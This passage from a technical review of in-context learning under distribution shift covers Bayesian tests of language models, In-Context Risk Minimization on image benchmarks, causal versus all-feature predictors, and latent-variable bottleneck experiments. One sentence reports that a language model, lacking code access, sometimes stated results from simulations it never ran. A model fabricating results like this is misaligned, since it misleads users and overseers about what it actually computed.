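The spread of the tasks matters as well as their number. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, treated each task as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained transformers only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. Each prompt contained 50 labelled examples. The transformers did well only on tasks within their training range when the angle was less than about 120 degrees, but did well in every direction when it was larger. An exact Bayesian could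 not have done this, because its prior would rule out every direction outside the training range. The untrained region was small, though, because 94% of all directions in ten dimensions lie within 120 degrees of any given one.

Narrow training also had an advantage, because the specialised transformers made smaller errors than ordinary least squares on familiar tasks when the context was short.

A network can learn the general rule even though memorising the training tasks gives a lower training loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The paper uses rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best adaptation to the data under limited resources. Training initially favours simple solutions, and a memorised solution becomes more complex with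 every additional task. As training continues, the memorised solution's lower loss can outweigh its complexity.

They express a network's prediction for a sequence $s$ as a weighted average,

$$h(s)\approx P(M)\,M(s)+\bigl(1-P(M)\bigr)\,G(s),$$

where $M$ is a predictor that knows the training tasks and $G$ is one that knows the wider distribution from which the researchers drew them. The weight $P(M)$ depends on the number of tasks and the amount of training. With only three fitted parameters, this formula almost perfectly predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training in each of three settings: drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification. It also accounts for a less welcome result. With an intermediate number of tasks, transformers first learned the general rule and then lost it as training continued, so they became worse at new tasks.

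If the same trade-off holds for a model trained on hospital records, training for a long time on records from a few hospitals should produce a model that recognises those hospitals, while training on records from thousands should produce one that has learned how hospitals vary. The evidence comes from small networks, each trained on a single family of tasks, so the thresholds are unlikely to carry over to large language models.

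### Further from the training range

A model can also face a familiar kind of task with unfamiliar inputs. Garg and colleagues found that their transformer handled several such changes reasonably well, including one where the new input came from a different region than the examples. In *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) tried larger changes. Their training inputs had ten components, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At test time they raised the average to 2 or 4, without changing how they generated the labels. The context contained up to 50 labelled examples. The transformers became less accurate but still learned from the examples when the average was 2, and no longer learned from them when it was 4.

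The shift should not matter to a Bayesian, because inputs with a higher average provide evidence about the coefficients in the same way. Least squares would have worked equally well after both shifts. The transformers had therefore learned a procedure that imitates least squares near the training inputs but fails far from them. Results on familiar inputs didn't reveal the problem, since the networks' ranking there did not predict their ranking after the shift.

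A recent theorem gives a general limit on how much harm a shift can do. In *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) consider a predictor $f$ that trains on tasks from a distribution $\mathbb P$ and then meets tasks from another distribution $\mathbb Q$. They prove that its expected losses $R$ under the two distributions satisfy

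$$|R_{\mathbb P}(f)-R_{\mathbb Q}(f)|\le c\,\mathbb W_1(\mathbb P,\mathbb Q).$$

The Wasserstein distance $\mathbb W_1$ is the smallest average distance the tasks in $\mathbb P$ would have to move to match those in $\mathbb Q$. In the hospital example, the tasks with rates of 20% and 80% are both 0.3 away from a task with a rate of 50%, so the distance is 0.3. The result covers any change in the task distribution, and the context is fully labelled.

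The constant $c$ depends on how abruptly the predictions can change with the context. It would be very large for the Bayesian model with two tasks, which predicts 0.50 if 50 of 100 patients are sick and 0.76 if 51 are. The theorem therefore guarantees little for a model that confidently picks one stored task.

The theorem also provides little information about how many examples adaptation takes. Liu and colleagues' bound for a prompt with $k$ examples includes a term proportional to $k^{-1/(d_x+d_y)}$, where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs. With ten inputs and one output, halving this term would take 2,048 times as many examples, although least squares can solve a noiseless linear problem of that size with ten. The distance also doesn't measure how many mechanisms changed. If a hospital's thermometers switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the data distribution shifts a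 long way, but a model that represents the thermometer separately needs to revise only one mechanism.

A model can also receive its prior in the context. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes networks that read several related datasets before the one they must predict. The earlier datasets act as the prior, so a user can change it without changing the weights. In the hospital example, records from other hospitals with rates near 50% could show the model that such rates occur. The context must then contain labelled data from similar environments as well as from the new one.

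### Tests on large language models

Nobody knows the full list of tasks in a large language model's training text, so researchers can't compare the model with an exact Bayesian predictor, which would need that list. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for the martingale property, which doesn't require the list. If a Bayesian predictor treats the order of its data as irrelevant, its predictions should stay the same on average when it generates more data and updates on them as if they were real. For example, the model that predicts 0.79 after three sick patients might generate a fourth. Its prediction rises to 0.798 if the generated patient is sick and falls to 0.765 if the patient is healthy, but the average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, remains 0.79.

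Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 on artificial data. After 50 yes-or-no observations, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but failures were more common when they generated 100. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on 80 written patient records, each stating whether the patient had a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

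The test rules out only Bayesian forecasters that assume the data come from one unchanging source. Suppose outbreaks at a hospital come and go. After three sick patients, a good forecaster should expect a high risk for the next patient but an ordinary risk for the thousandth. Its forecasts would drift, so it would fail the test even though they were sound. Xie and colleagues' account doesn't imply that models should pass either, because the order of the text carries information in a hidden Markov model. Reordering the same four examples changed the accuracy of one of their transformers by 10 to 40 percentage points.

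Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models depend on order and ask how much this costs. Let $b$ be the ideal Bayesian forecast, $q^g$ the model's forecast when it reads the examples in order $g$, and $\bar q$ its average forecast over all orders. Then

$$\mathbb E_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0,$$

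where $J$ is the extra loss from relying on a single order. For yes-or-no data with 256 observations in the context, the total on the left was 0.020 bits per prediction for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion. For comparison, forecasting 58% when the right forecast is 50% costs about 0.02 bits. These figures include a small correction that prevents forecasts of exactly zero.

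The models were also closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequencies, especially when the context was short. But that forecast is little more than the frequencies computed after adding half a count to each category. The result shows that the models estimate frequencies sensibly, but it provides no evidence that they recognise environments, let alone causes.

In another reply, *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 answer the same ordinary multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the context. The model's average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. The drift nearly disappeared when the prompt began with five answers that the model had given separately. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. Because a model's own answers contain no new information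 about its surroundings, the experiment tests consistency more than adaptation.

The newest tests show that reasoning before answering makes a large difference. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, created artificial worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the prior probability of each class and the exact rules that produce the results. The model chose an experiment, read the result and stated new probabilities, up to six times. Without reasoning, all five open-weight models updated badly. On average, the probability they gave to the true class ended up more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three newer models computed almost exact probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian.

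In a harder version, no formula gives the answer and the model has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without access to code it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

These models inferred the task by written calculation, with the candidates listed in the prompt. In Xie and colleagues' account, the network instead applies a prior learned in training, in a single pass. A reasoning model may therefore be able to treat a hidden intervention as its latent task even if its training never varied in that way, provided it is given a list of the possible interventions and their effects. When a shift is unannounced and no list is available, the model has to think of the candidates itself. A game of twenty questions about animals came closer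 to this situation, because the models had to generate their own hypotheses. Reasoning helped there too, but even the best model's updates were mostly consistent only for the first ten questions.

### When the latent task is causal

The mixture formula contains no causal terms. A latent task is any variable that separates the training environments in a way that improves prediction. It is an intervention or a causal graph only if the training environments differed in their interventions or causal graphs.

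A model trained on data from the hospitals with outbreaks and false positives might need to infer more or less from its context, depending on how the hospitals vary.

| How the training hospitals differ | What is enough to infer | A change the model may still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three fixed types: normal, outbreak, or raised false positives | The type of hospital | An outbreak together with raised false positives |
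| Outbreaks and false positives in many combinations | A setting for each mechanism | A drug that removes the symptom |
| As above, but the symptom causes the disease in some and results from it in others, and some contexts include treated patients | The settings and the direction of the arrow | A change to a mechanism that was constant in training |

The treated patients in the last row are essential. Suppose the disease causes the symptom in half of the training environments and the symptom causes the disease in the other half, but both halves produce identical records. The two graphs then give the same predictions for every context, so distinguishing them would not lower a network's training loss.

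If training also includes the drug that removes the symptom, the graphs now imply different rates of sickness among treated patients, 10% under one and about 3% under the other. A model whose context contains only untreated patients can't determine which graph applies, so its best answer is the average, about 6%. A hundred treated and diagnosed patients in the context would typically raise the odds in favour of the right graph to about 50 to 1. The model would then have inferred a causal arrow from context, using the same formula that identifies a type of hospital. This is why researchers who train transformers on simulated causal systems deliberately vary the graph and the interventions.

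*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* argues that successful updating in a language model doesn't explain where any causal understanding came from. In the hospital example the source is clear, because the designer chose which graphs and interventions to include. The source is much harder to trace for a large language model. Its training text describes many interventions and their results, including reports of clinical trials, repairs and policy changes, but as Xie and colleagues point out, it is difficult to check whether a particular task occurs in a dataset of that size. Correct adaptation to an intervention therefore doesn't by itself show whether the model inferred which mechanism had changed or recognised a case it had read about.

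## Adapting from unlabelled inputs: evidence from image benchmarks

In the protein experiment, the language models' prompt included the exact rules of their artificial world. An image classifier at a new hospital has only the earlier, unlabelled images as context when it labels each new one. Since those images fit many possible relations between inputs and labels, a model that adapts to them must rely on what it learned in training about how environments differ.

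### In-Context Risk Minimization

Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2024), in *Context is Environment*, proposed a way of training a transformer to do this, which they call In-Context Risk Minimization (ICRM). It needs labelled examples from several environments and a record of which example came from which environment. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose one training environment at random and draw $t$ examples from it.
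2. Put the inputs in a sequence $x_1,\dots,x_t$.
3. For each position $j$, have the transformer predict the label $y_j$ from the input $x_j$ and the context $c_j=(x_1,\dots,x_{j-1})$.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the total error over all $t$ predictions.

The labels affect the weights but never enter the context. At test time the weights are fixed, and the model receives inputs one by one from a single new environment, adding each to the context for the next.

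The context at position 1 is empty, so training also includes predictions made without context. Gupta and colleagues prove that, in this case, an ideally trained model makes the same predictions as empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard method of pooling all the training data and fitting one predictor. Suppose that half the training hospitals are normal and half have an outbreak, with the same numbers as before. Among all patients with the symptom, 63% are sick, so with an empty context the model gives a patient with the symptom a 0.63 probability of being sick.

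With a long context from a training environment, the model does as well as if somebody had told it which environment it was in:

$$H(Y\mid X,C_t)\;\longrightarrow\;H(Y\mid X,E)\quad\text{as the context grows}.$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label $Y$, $C_t$ is the context and $E$ is the environment. In the example, the model would change its answer to 0.31 if the symptom rate in its inputs were 26%, or to 0.80 if the rate were 50%.

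This theorem assumes that the unlabelled context eventually reveals what matters about the environment for the prediction. The assumption would fail if the training data also included hospitals with raised false positives, because they have the same symptom rate as hospitals with an outbreak. If both kinds were equally common, the model would predict 0.48 at both, however many patients it had seen.

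For new environments, Gupta and colleagues assume that the label generates the input and that inputs with the same label are normally distributed. Unlabelled inputs can then reveal two clusters, but not which label each cluster has. The researchers therefore compare the new environment with the training ones. Suppose that at the training hospital healthy patients have an average temperature of 37 degrees and sick patients 39, written as the point (37, 39). Swapping the labels gives (39, 37). A new hospital's thermometers read one degree low, so its clusters are centred at 36 and 38. The point (36, 38) is closer to (37, 39) than to (39, 37), so the model correctly takes the warmer patients to be the sick ones.

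Now suppose a new infection lowers the temperature of sick patients to 35. The true point is then (37, 35), which is closer to the swapped version. A model that follows the same rule will label healthy patients sick and sick patients healthy, and seeing more unlabelled patients won't correct the error.

According to the theorem, some in-context algorithm makes the best possible predictions, given infinitely long contexts, in every new environment that is closer to a training environment than to any swapped one. The algorithm doesn't need to identify what changed, as long as the change was too small to make the labels look reversed. The theorem doesn't show that ICRM's training finds this algorithm.

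### How an average can reveal a stable coefficient

Gupta and colleagues use a small regression problem to argue that context can uncover relations that hold in every environment. The target is

$$y=\alpha x_1+\beta\mu_2^e+\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_2^e$ is the average of a second input, $x_2$, in environment $e$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The value of $x_2$ for an individual case has no effect of its own.

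For example, suppose $\alpha=1$, $\beta=2$ and $x_2=\tfrac12x_1+m+v$, where $x_1$ and $v$ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The offset $m$ is $+1$ in half the environments and $-1$ in the rest, so the mean of $x_2$ in each environment is $m$.

ERM sees only $x_1$ and $x_2$, so it has to estimate $m$ from a single case. The best linear estimate is half of $x_2-\tfrac12x_1$. If we put this into the equation for $y$, we get

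$$\hat y=x_1+2\cdot\tfrac12\left(x_2-\tfrac12x_1\right)=\tfrac12x_1+x_2.$$

The coefficient of $x_1$ is half what it should be, and $x_2$ appears to matter although it doesn't. In the training environments, the mean squared error exceeds the unavoidable noise by 2. If $x_2$ stops depending on $x_1$ in a new environment, the error also includes $\tfrac12x_1$, so the mean squared error grows as $x_1$ becomes more variable.

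A model that also receives the environment's averages learns the correct equation, $\hat y=x_1+2\mu_2^e$. Gupta and colleagues supply these averages directly, but a transformer could estimate them from its context. The average of $x_2$ over 25 unlabelled inputs is accurate enough to reduce the excess error from 2 to 0.2.

They also claim that ICRM keeps the correct coefficient of $x_1$ when it has no context at test time. This seems to contradict their theorem that ICRM without context behaves like ERM, but the theorem describes a model also trained without the averages, while the regression model always receives them during training.

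Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, ran a similar experiment in which a hidden variable $U$ affects both the input and the outcome, and its average differs between environments. Within each environment the outcome rises with the input, but a linear model fitted to the pooled data had a negative slope. Adding summaries of the inputs in each environment, such as their mean and quantiles, made the slope positive, but the model was still less accurate than one given $U$.

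In both examples, unlabelled context helps because it provides evidence about an unobserved quantity. The model doesn't need to identify that quantity or learn how it produces the outcome. In the regression, the average of $x_2$ might affect $y$ directly, or some other feature of the environment might affect both. The predictions are the same in either case until somebody intervenes to change that average.

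### Results on four image benchmarks

Gupta and colleagues tested ICRM on new environments from several image datasets. FEMNIST contains handwritten digits and letters, and each writer is an environment. In Rotated MNIST, digits are rotated by a different angle in each environment. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Tiny ImageNet-C contains photographs of objects, with the images corrupted in different ways.

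Besides ERM, the baselines for ICRM are two methods that use unlabelled test inputs. Adaptive Risk Minimization (ARM) averages these inputs into a summary and gives it to the classifier along with the new image. Test Entropy Minimization (TENT) is a form of test-time adaptation that updates some of the network's weights to make its predictions more confident. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the number of unlabelled test images in brackets.

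| Dataset | ERM | ARM (100) | TENT (100) | ICRM (0) | ICRM (25) | ICRM (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 79.3 | 84.6 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 94.2 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 68.6 | 59.7 | 89.4 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 90.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8 | 31.0 | 2.1 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.2 |

These figures are the same in the 2023 preprint by Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, but its version of the theorem about new environments omits the condition that contexts are infinitely long.

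ICRM was the most accurate method on all four datasets once it had 25 images, and further images added little. It also helped in the hardest environments. On FEMNIST, its lowest accuracy for any writer rose from 59.8% without context to 70.6% with 100 images, compared with 59.0% for ERM.

TENT's results varied much more. On Camelyon17, it raised accuracy from 67.9% to 89.4%. On Tiny ImageNet-C, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 1.6% after 25 images and was still 2.1% after 100. Gupta and colleagues don't diagnose the failure, but the model seems to have collapsed into giving every image the same confident answer, which TENT's objective can cause. ICRM can't collapse this way during use because its weights don't change.

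These tests covered only a few kinds of shift, with new environments that contained unfamiliar handwriting, angles, hospitals or image corruptions. Gupta and colleagues did not test shifts in which a feature that used to indicate one label starts to indicate another, and left these for future work.

### How much of the gain comes from context

ICRM's lead over ERM could come from inferring something about the test environment, from the transformer itself, or from the effect of this kind of training on the features the network learns. Gupta and colleagues ran two further experiments that help separate these explanations. In one, they mixed images from all the training environments in every training sequence, but still tested on sequences from a single new environment. In the other, they trained the same network without any context.

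| Dataset | ICRM (0) | ICRM (100) | Mixed (0) | Mixed (100) | Same network, no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 78.7 | 87.8 | 77.6 | 80.9 | 77.4 |
| Rotated MNIST | 93.6 | 96.2 | 88.9 | 92.7 | 94.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 92.9 | 90.7 | 50.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 38.3 | 39.2 | 38.4 | 39.3 | 29.7 |

FEMNIST provides the best evidence of adaptation. With 100 images of context, ICRM gained 9.1 points, while the network trained on mixed sequences gained 3.3. Another writer's characters are probably less useful as context because one person's 2 may look like another person's Z.

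The remaining 3.3 points are harder to explain. The images in a mixed sequence are independent draws from one pool, so earlier images carry no information about the next label. The network may have been trained too little on empty contexts, which occur only once in each training sequence. If ICRM has the same weakness, only about six of its nine points come from inferring something about the writer.

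On Rotated MNIST, mixing made the network less accurate at every context length, but the network still gained 3.8 points from context, compared with 2.6 for ICRM. So a rise in accuracy with context does not by itself show that a network has inferred its environment.

The result on Camelyon17 has a different explanation. ICRM reached 92.0% before it had seen any context, and its accuracy fell slightly when it received some, so the gain over ERM can't come from inferring the test hospital from other images. The gain doesn't depend on training sequences from a single hospital either, since the version trained on mixed sequences reached 92.9%. The transformer alone isn't enough, because the same network trained without context scored 50.1%, which is about chance. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context leads the network to learn features that ERM ignores. They don't identify these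 features, so it is unclear whether these features are related to the causes of the images' appearance. Most of the gain on Tiny ImageNet-C also appeared without context.

Gupta and colleagues also examined attention scores, which measure how strongly a transformer draws on each earlier image. When the new image showed a train, for example, the network attended to other trains and a bus. But this was on Tiny ImageNet-C, where 100 context images improved accuracy by less than one point. The scores show that the network finds similar images, but not that it uses them to adapt.

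### When unlabelled context cannot help

ICRM belongs to a family of methods called marginal transfer learning, which give a predictor both the new input and information about the distribution of inputs in its environment. Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, worked out when this can help. Let $S$ be a set of unlabelled inputs from the same environment as the input $X$. They prove that $S$ can improve the prediction of $Y$ only if

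$$I(E;S\mid X)>0\quad\text{and}\quad I(Y;E\mid X)>0,$$

where $I(A;B\mid X)$ measures how much $B$ reveals about $A$ to somebody who already knows $X$. The set must therefore reveal something about the environment that the single input does not, and the environment must affect the relation between input and label. If $S$ identifies the environment completely, these two conditions are also sufficient.

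Covariate shift fails the condition on the right, so even a perfect model would gain nothing from knowing which environment it was in.

The condition on the left fails when a single input reveals its environment. Müller and colleagues give the example of a medical scan whose edges show which brand of machine produced it. A classifier can adjust to the brand without seeing any other scans. The same may be true of Tiny ImageNet-C, since one blurred photograph is usually enough to show the blur. That would fit the small effect of context there.

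Researchers can check both conditions by training ordinary models, for example by comparing a classifier that receives the environment's label with one that doesn't. Müller and colleagues did this for two image benchmarks. In PACS, which contains photographs, paintings and other styles of picture, one image was enough to identify the style almost perfectly. In OfficeHome, a set of images revealed more about the environment than one image, but even the true environment label didn't improve classification. As the theorem predicts, context gave no benefit on either benchmark.

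A model can also detect that an environment is new without predicting well in it. Müller and colleagues trained models on every season except winter to predict bicycle rentals from the weather. With unlabelled context, the mean squared error was 2.09 in the familiar seasons and 5.7 in winter, compared with 2.21 and 6.08 without it. Yet the model's summary of its context distinguished winter from the other seasons perfectly, while single inputs did little better than chance.

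Such a warning is useful if a safer model is available. In the ColoredMNIST benchmark, the task is to tell whether a digit is below 5. The digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every environment. Its colour gives the right label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% in the third. Müller and colleagues used the summary of the context to choose between a standard model and one that uses only shape. They assumed that the shape-only model was already available.

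| Model | Accuracy in familiar environments | Accuracy in the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Shape only | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Choice based on a set of images | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Choice based on one image | 84.0% | 14.0% |

A model can detect the change from a set of unlabelled images because shape and colour point to the same label in 70% and 65% of images in the training environments, but in only 30% in the new one. These rates would be the same if colour had stayed reliable and shape had become misleading. The model therefore can't tell from unlabelled context which cue has changed, and it is the designer who decides to trust shape. With labelled context, a model could learn to read the colours in reverse and be right about 90% of the time, more often than the shape-only model can.

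### Spurious correlations in labelled context

Colour in this benchmark is spuriously correlated with the label, meaning that the correlation may vanish or reverse in other environments. Gupta and colleagues warn that an in-context learner might come to rely on such correlations where they predict the label well. Including labels in the context should reduce this risk. For example, ten labelled images from the third environment would typically include nine in which colour pointed to the wrong label.

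Trained transformers don't always use this evidence. *In-Context Adaptation* (2026) reports tests of transformers on a benchmark adapted from research on invariant prediction, with a few demonstrations from a new environment in the context. Transformers trained by next-token prediction tended to follow spurious correlations and failed to adapt. Rebuilding the context with Adaptive Context Engineering improved the results significantly, so at least part of the failure depended on how the evidence was presented.

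The variety of the training tasks matters here too. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained transformers to classify inputs with spurious features. When all the training sequences came from one classification task, conventional training produced a model that stored the task in its weights and didn't use the context. They developed a technique that avoids this, and the resulting model matched and sometimes beat ERM and GroupDRO (which trains for the worst-performing group in the data). But it did not generalise well to other tasks. They had to train on a diverse collection of synthetic tasks to get a model that could handle unseen ones. A model trained with only one spurious feature can learn to ignore it without learning how to recognise others.

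### Do causal features transfer better?

Another response to spurious correlations is to give the model only the causes of the label. If the mechanism that produces the label stays the same, a predictor based on all the label's direct causes should remain valid when other mechanisms change. Such a predictor would not need context or time to adapt.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this idea on 16 tabular prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used published research to identify features that almost certainly affect the label, and a larger set that arguably do. In the diabetes task, for example, they classed education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. Obesity was only arguably a cause, because diabetes treatment can lead to weight gain. They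 then trained many kinds of model on each set of features and tested them in new environments, such as other demographic groups.

Models that used all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new environments. They also lost no more accuracy than the causal models when moved to a new environment, except in predicting hospital deaths. There, the causal model lost less accuracy only because it predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone. Causal models did much the same in seven of the 16 tasks. In all five tasks with features that were clearly effects of the label, adding those features to the causes improved accuracy in new environments. Methods designed to find invariant or causal predictors did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

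These results are strong evidence against discarding non-causal features in data of this kind, but weaker evidence about causal knowledge in general, because the lists of causes were incomplete. For sepsis, Nastl and Hardt classified only five of 40 features as clearly causal and 39 as arguably causal, so neither set provides a sharp test. To check whether mistakes in their classification could explain the result, they removed and added single features and tried 500 random subsets for each task. The only notable exceptions came from a task about predicting students' answers, where models did better without the feature for which skill a question tested, even though it is one of the clearest causes in the study.

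Nastl and Hardt also acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee for causal predictors is weaker than its reputation suggests. A causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error if the other variables can undergo arbitrarily large interventions. When the shifts are mild, an effect of the label may still be good evidence about it, and ignoring that evidence reduces accuracy. In their simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift. They add that causal relations can also vary between places. For example, smaller classes may improve teaching outcomes in Tennessee but have much less effect in California.

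Reddy and colleagues offer another explanation, in which unrecorded common causes of the features and the label differ between environments. The relation between the recorded causes and the label then changes too, so no invariant predictor may be available. Extra features can help, even if they don't affect the label, because they provide information about the unrecorded causes. An environment's average helped in the same way in the regression example.

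*When Shifts Happen*, a set of slides for a 2026 conference, reports the accuracy of several methods in new environments. Gradient-boosted decision trees scored 69.9% with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. An ordinary neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal features (73.8%) than with all features (73.3%). So the large difference is between the short list of causal features and the other two sets. Invariant risk minimisation scored no more than 64.9% with any of the three sets.

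The choice of benchmark could also favour models that use every predictive feature, including spurious ones. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al., 2024) argues that a dataset can test for causal features only if its spurious correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new environment. Otherwise, a model that relies on them will still do well. ColoredMNIST meets this requirement by design. Many natural datasets may not, but then models also have less need of causal features to do well on them.

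*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, a theory paper by Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), helps to reconcile these findings by analysing what a few labelled cases from the new environment add. The setting is linear regression with plenty of data from the old environment and $n$ labelled cases from the new one. Partial causal knowledge narrows the options to $k$ sets of features that might have kept their relation to the label. In the paper's example, a model predicts skin cancer in a new population. The causes of the disease are a safe choice of features, but adding one of its symptoms would be better if the mechanism behind that symptom hasn't changed.

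Let $\Delta$ be the difference in expected squared error between the best candidate and its nearest rival. Kostin and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the labelled cases are enough to exploit the best candidate if

$$\Delta\gtrsim\frac{\log k}{n},$$

provided that the old data are plentiful and the inputs haven't moved too far. If $\Delta$ is smaller, no algorithm can reliably exploit the list. With two candidates and 50 cases, the threshold is about 0.014 times the constant. Large shifts tend to create large differences between the candidates, so this is where causal knowledge saves the most data. After a small shift, the candidates may be too similar to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one then costs little.

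Their procedure trains new predictors instead of reading the cases as context, but the lower limit applies to every algorithm, including a transformer that receives the same labelled cases in its prompt. Kostin and colleagues also note that ERM still often beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks. They attribute this to training environments that often don't reveal which features are invariant, and to invariant features that may predict poorly in the environment where the model will be used.

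## Having the right latent variable and using it

Even when a context holds enough information for a model to adapt, the model may use it badly. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, found no general benefit from forcing a transformer to infer the latent task. They were testing a popular explanation, that transformers take a shortcut by comparing the new input with the examples and answering based on the most similar ones, without working out the latent task. If this is why they fail in new conditions, forcing them to infer the task should make them more robust.

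### A transformer forced to summarise its context

Mittal and colleagues compared two designs with similar numbers of parameters. In a standard transformer, the new input $x_*$ can draw directly on every labelled example in the context $\mathcal D$. In the bottleneck design, one transformer compresses the examples into a small vector $z_\psi(\mathcal D)$, and a second network sees only that vector and the new input:

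$$\text{standard: } p_\varphi(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal D)\qquad\qquad \text{bottleneck: } p_\gamma\bigl(y_*\mid x_*,z_\psi(\mathcal D)\bigr).$$

The vector is too small to store all the examples, so the second network can't look up similar ones. The first network has to summarise what the examples have in common. In linear regression, for instance, the obvious summary is the coefficients.

The researchers trained both designs from scratch on regression, classification and reasoning tasks. The contexts typically contained 16 to 128 labelled examples, and the models had to answer immediately after reading them.

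In a task called Alchemy, potions turn stones into other stones according to hidden rules. The rules consist of one of 109 graphs, one of 48 ways of matching potions to their effects, and one of 32 ways of matching stones to their hidden properties, which makes 167,424 possible environments. The model reads a list of transformations and predicts the result of another. The graph shows which stones can turn into which, so it is more like a map of possible moves than a diagram of variables and their causes, though Mittal and colleagues call it causal.

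Another task used real data from experiments in which biologists had targeted one or two genes in a group of cells. The model received the activity of 5,000 genes in some of the cells, then predicted the missing half of the measurements for another cell. Its input didn't identify the targeted genes, so each experiment was a latent intervention.

### Two tests outside the training distribution

For regression and classification, Mittal and colleagues drew the new inputs from a distribution three times as wide as in training, but did not change the latent tasks or the context examples. For the reasoning tasks, they tested new combinations of familiar parts. In the gene task, for example, they tested the models on pairs of targeted genes that had never occurred together in training.

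Both designs predicted accurately within the training distribution, where the standard transformer was usually slightly better. Both did much worse on distant inputs in the regression tasks, though the standard transformer got worse by a little less. Both generalised fairly well in classification and on the new combinations, with similar accuracy.

The gene task is the closest to a hospital where something has changed without notice. Both designs handled unfamiliar pairs of targeted genes, but this didn't require knowledge of how genes regulate one another, because the context already included other cells' responses to the same intervention.

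### Finding the fault

The bottleneck might have failed to help because the summary was wrong, or because the second network used a correct summary badly. Mittal and colleagues tested these explanations separately.

They first rewarded the model during training for including the true latent variable in its summary. This made almost no difference, apart from a small improvement on a pattern-completion task from intelligence tests. The summary usually contained the variable even without this reward. A linear probe could read it accurately in most tasks, but was less accurate when the variable was hard to infer, as in complex nonlinear regression.

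Mittal and colleagues then replaced the second network with the true prediction rule. In linear regression, this meant converting the summary into coefficients and multiplying them by the new input. Accuracy outside the training distribution improved substantially, and the modified model solved most of the tasks. Nonlinear regression was again an exception. Its latent variable is the full set of weights of a small neural network, which they suspect are too difficult to infer from the examples.

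A model can infer the latent variable correctly and still make a wrong prediction. Suppose the context shows that $y=2x$, and the new input is 6. If nearly all the training inputs were between −2 and 2, the second network may have learned a curve that matches multiplication in that range and flattens out beyond it. Its answer for 6 could then be far from 12, even though the summary contains the exact coefficient.

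The distant-input test shows this weakness under covariate shift, so inferring the latent variable could still be useful when a mechanism changes. The test shows only that a model also needs a rule for applying the variable that works in the new conditions.

### From reading a variable to changing it

The probes found the latent variable in the summary, but that doesn't show that the second network used it. The probes in ForkWorld have the same limitation. Mittal and colleagues note that when researchers edit activations until a probe decodes a different latent variable, the network's predictions often don't change to match.

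A probe may also recover the latent variable because it was already easy to read from the input. To check this, Mittal and colleagues trained linear probes on the raw context examples. These were much less accurate than the probes on the summary, so the network had done some of the inference.

To find out whether the network used what it had inferred, they carried out an intervention on its activations in Alchemy:

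1. Take two environments that differ in only one hidden component, such as the graph.
2. Run the model on a context from each environment and record its activations.
3. Copy a ten-dimensional part of the activations from the second run into the first.
4. Check whether the model now gives the answer that would be correct if only that component had changed.

The method, called distributed alignment search, learns which part to copy by trying to produce the right answers. Mittal and colleagues therefore measured its success on pairs of environments that they had not used in the search. They also allowed for cases in which changing the component doesn't change the correct answer. If $A$ is the accuracy with the copied activations and $A_0$ the accuracy without them, the score is

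$$\frac{A-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

For example, if 60% of answers would be right without the edit and 90% are right with it, the score is 0.75.

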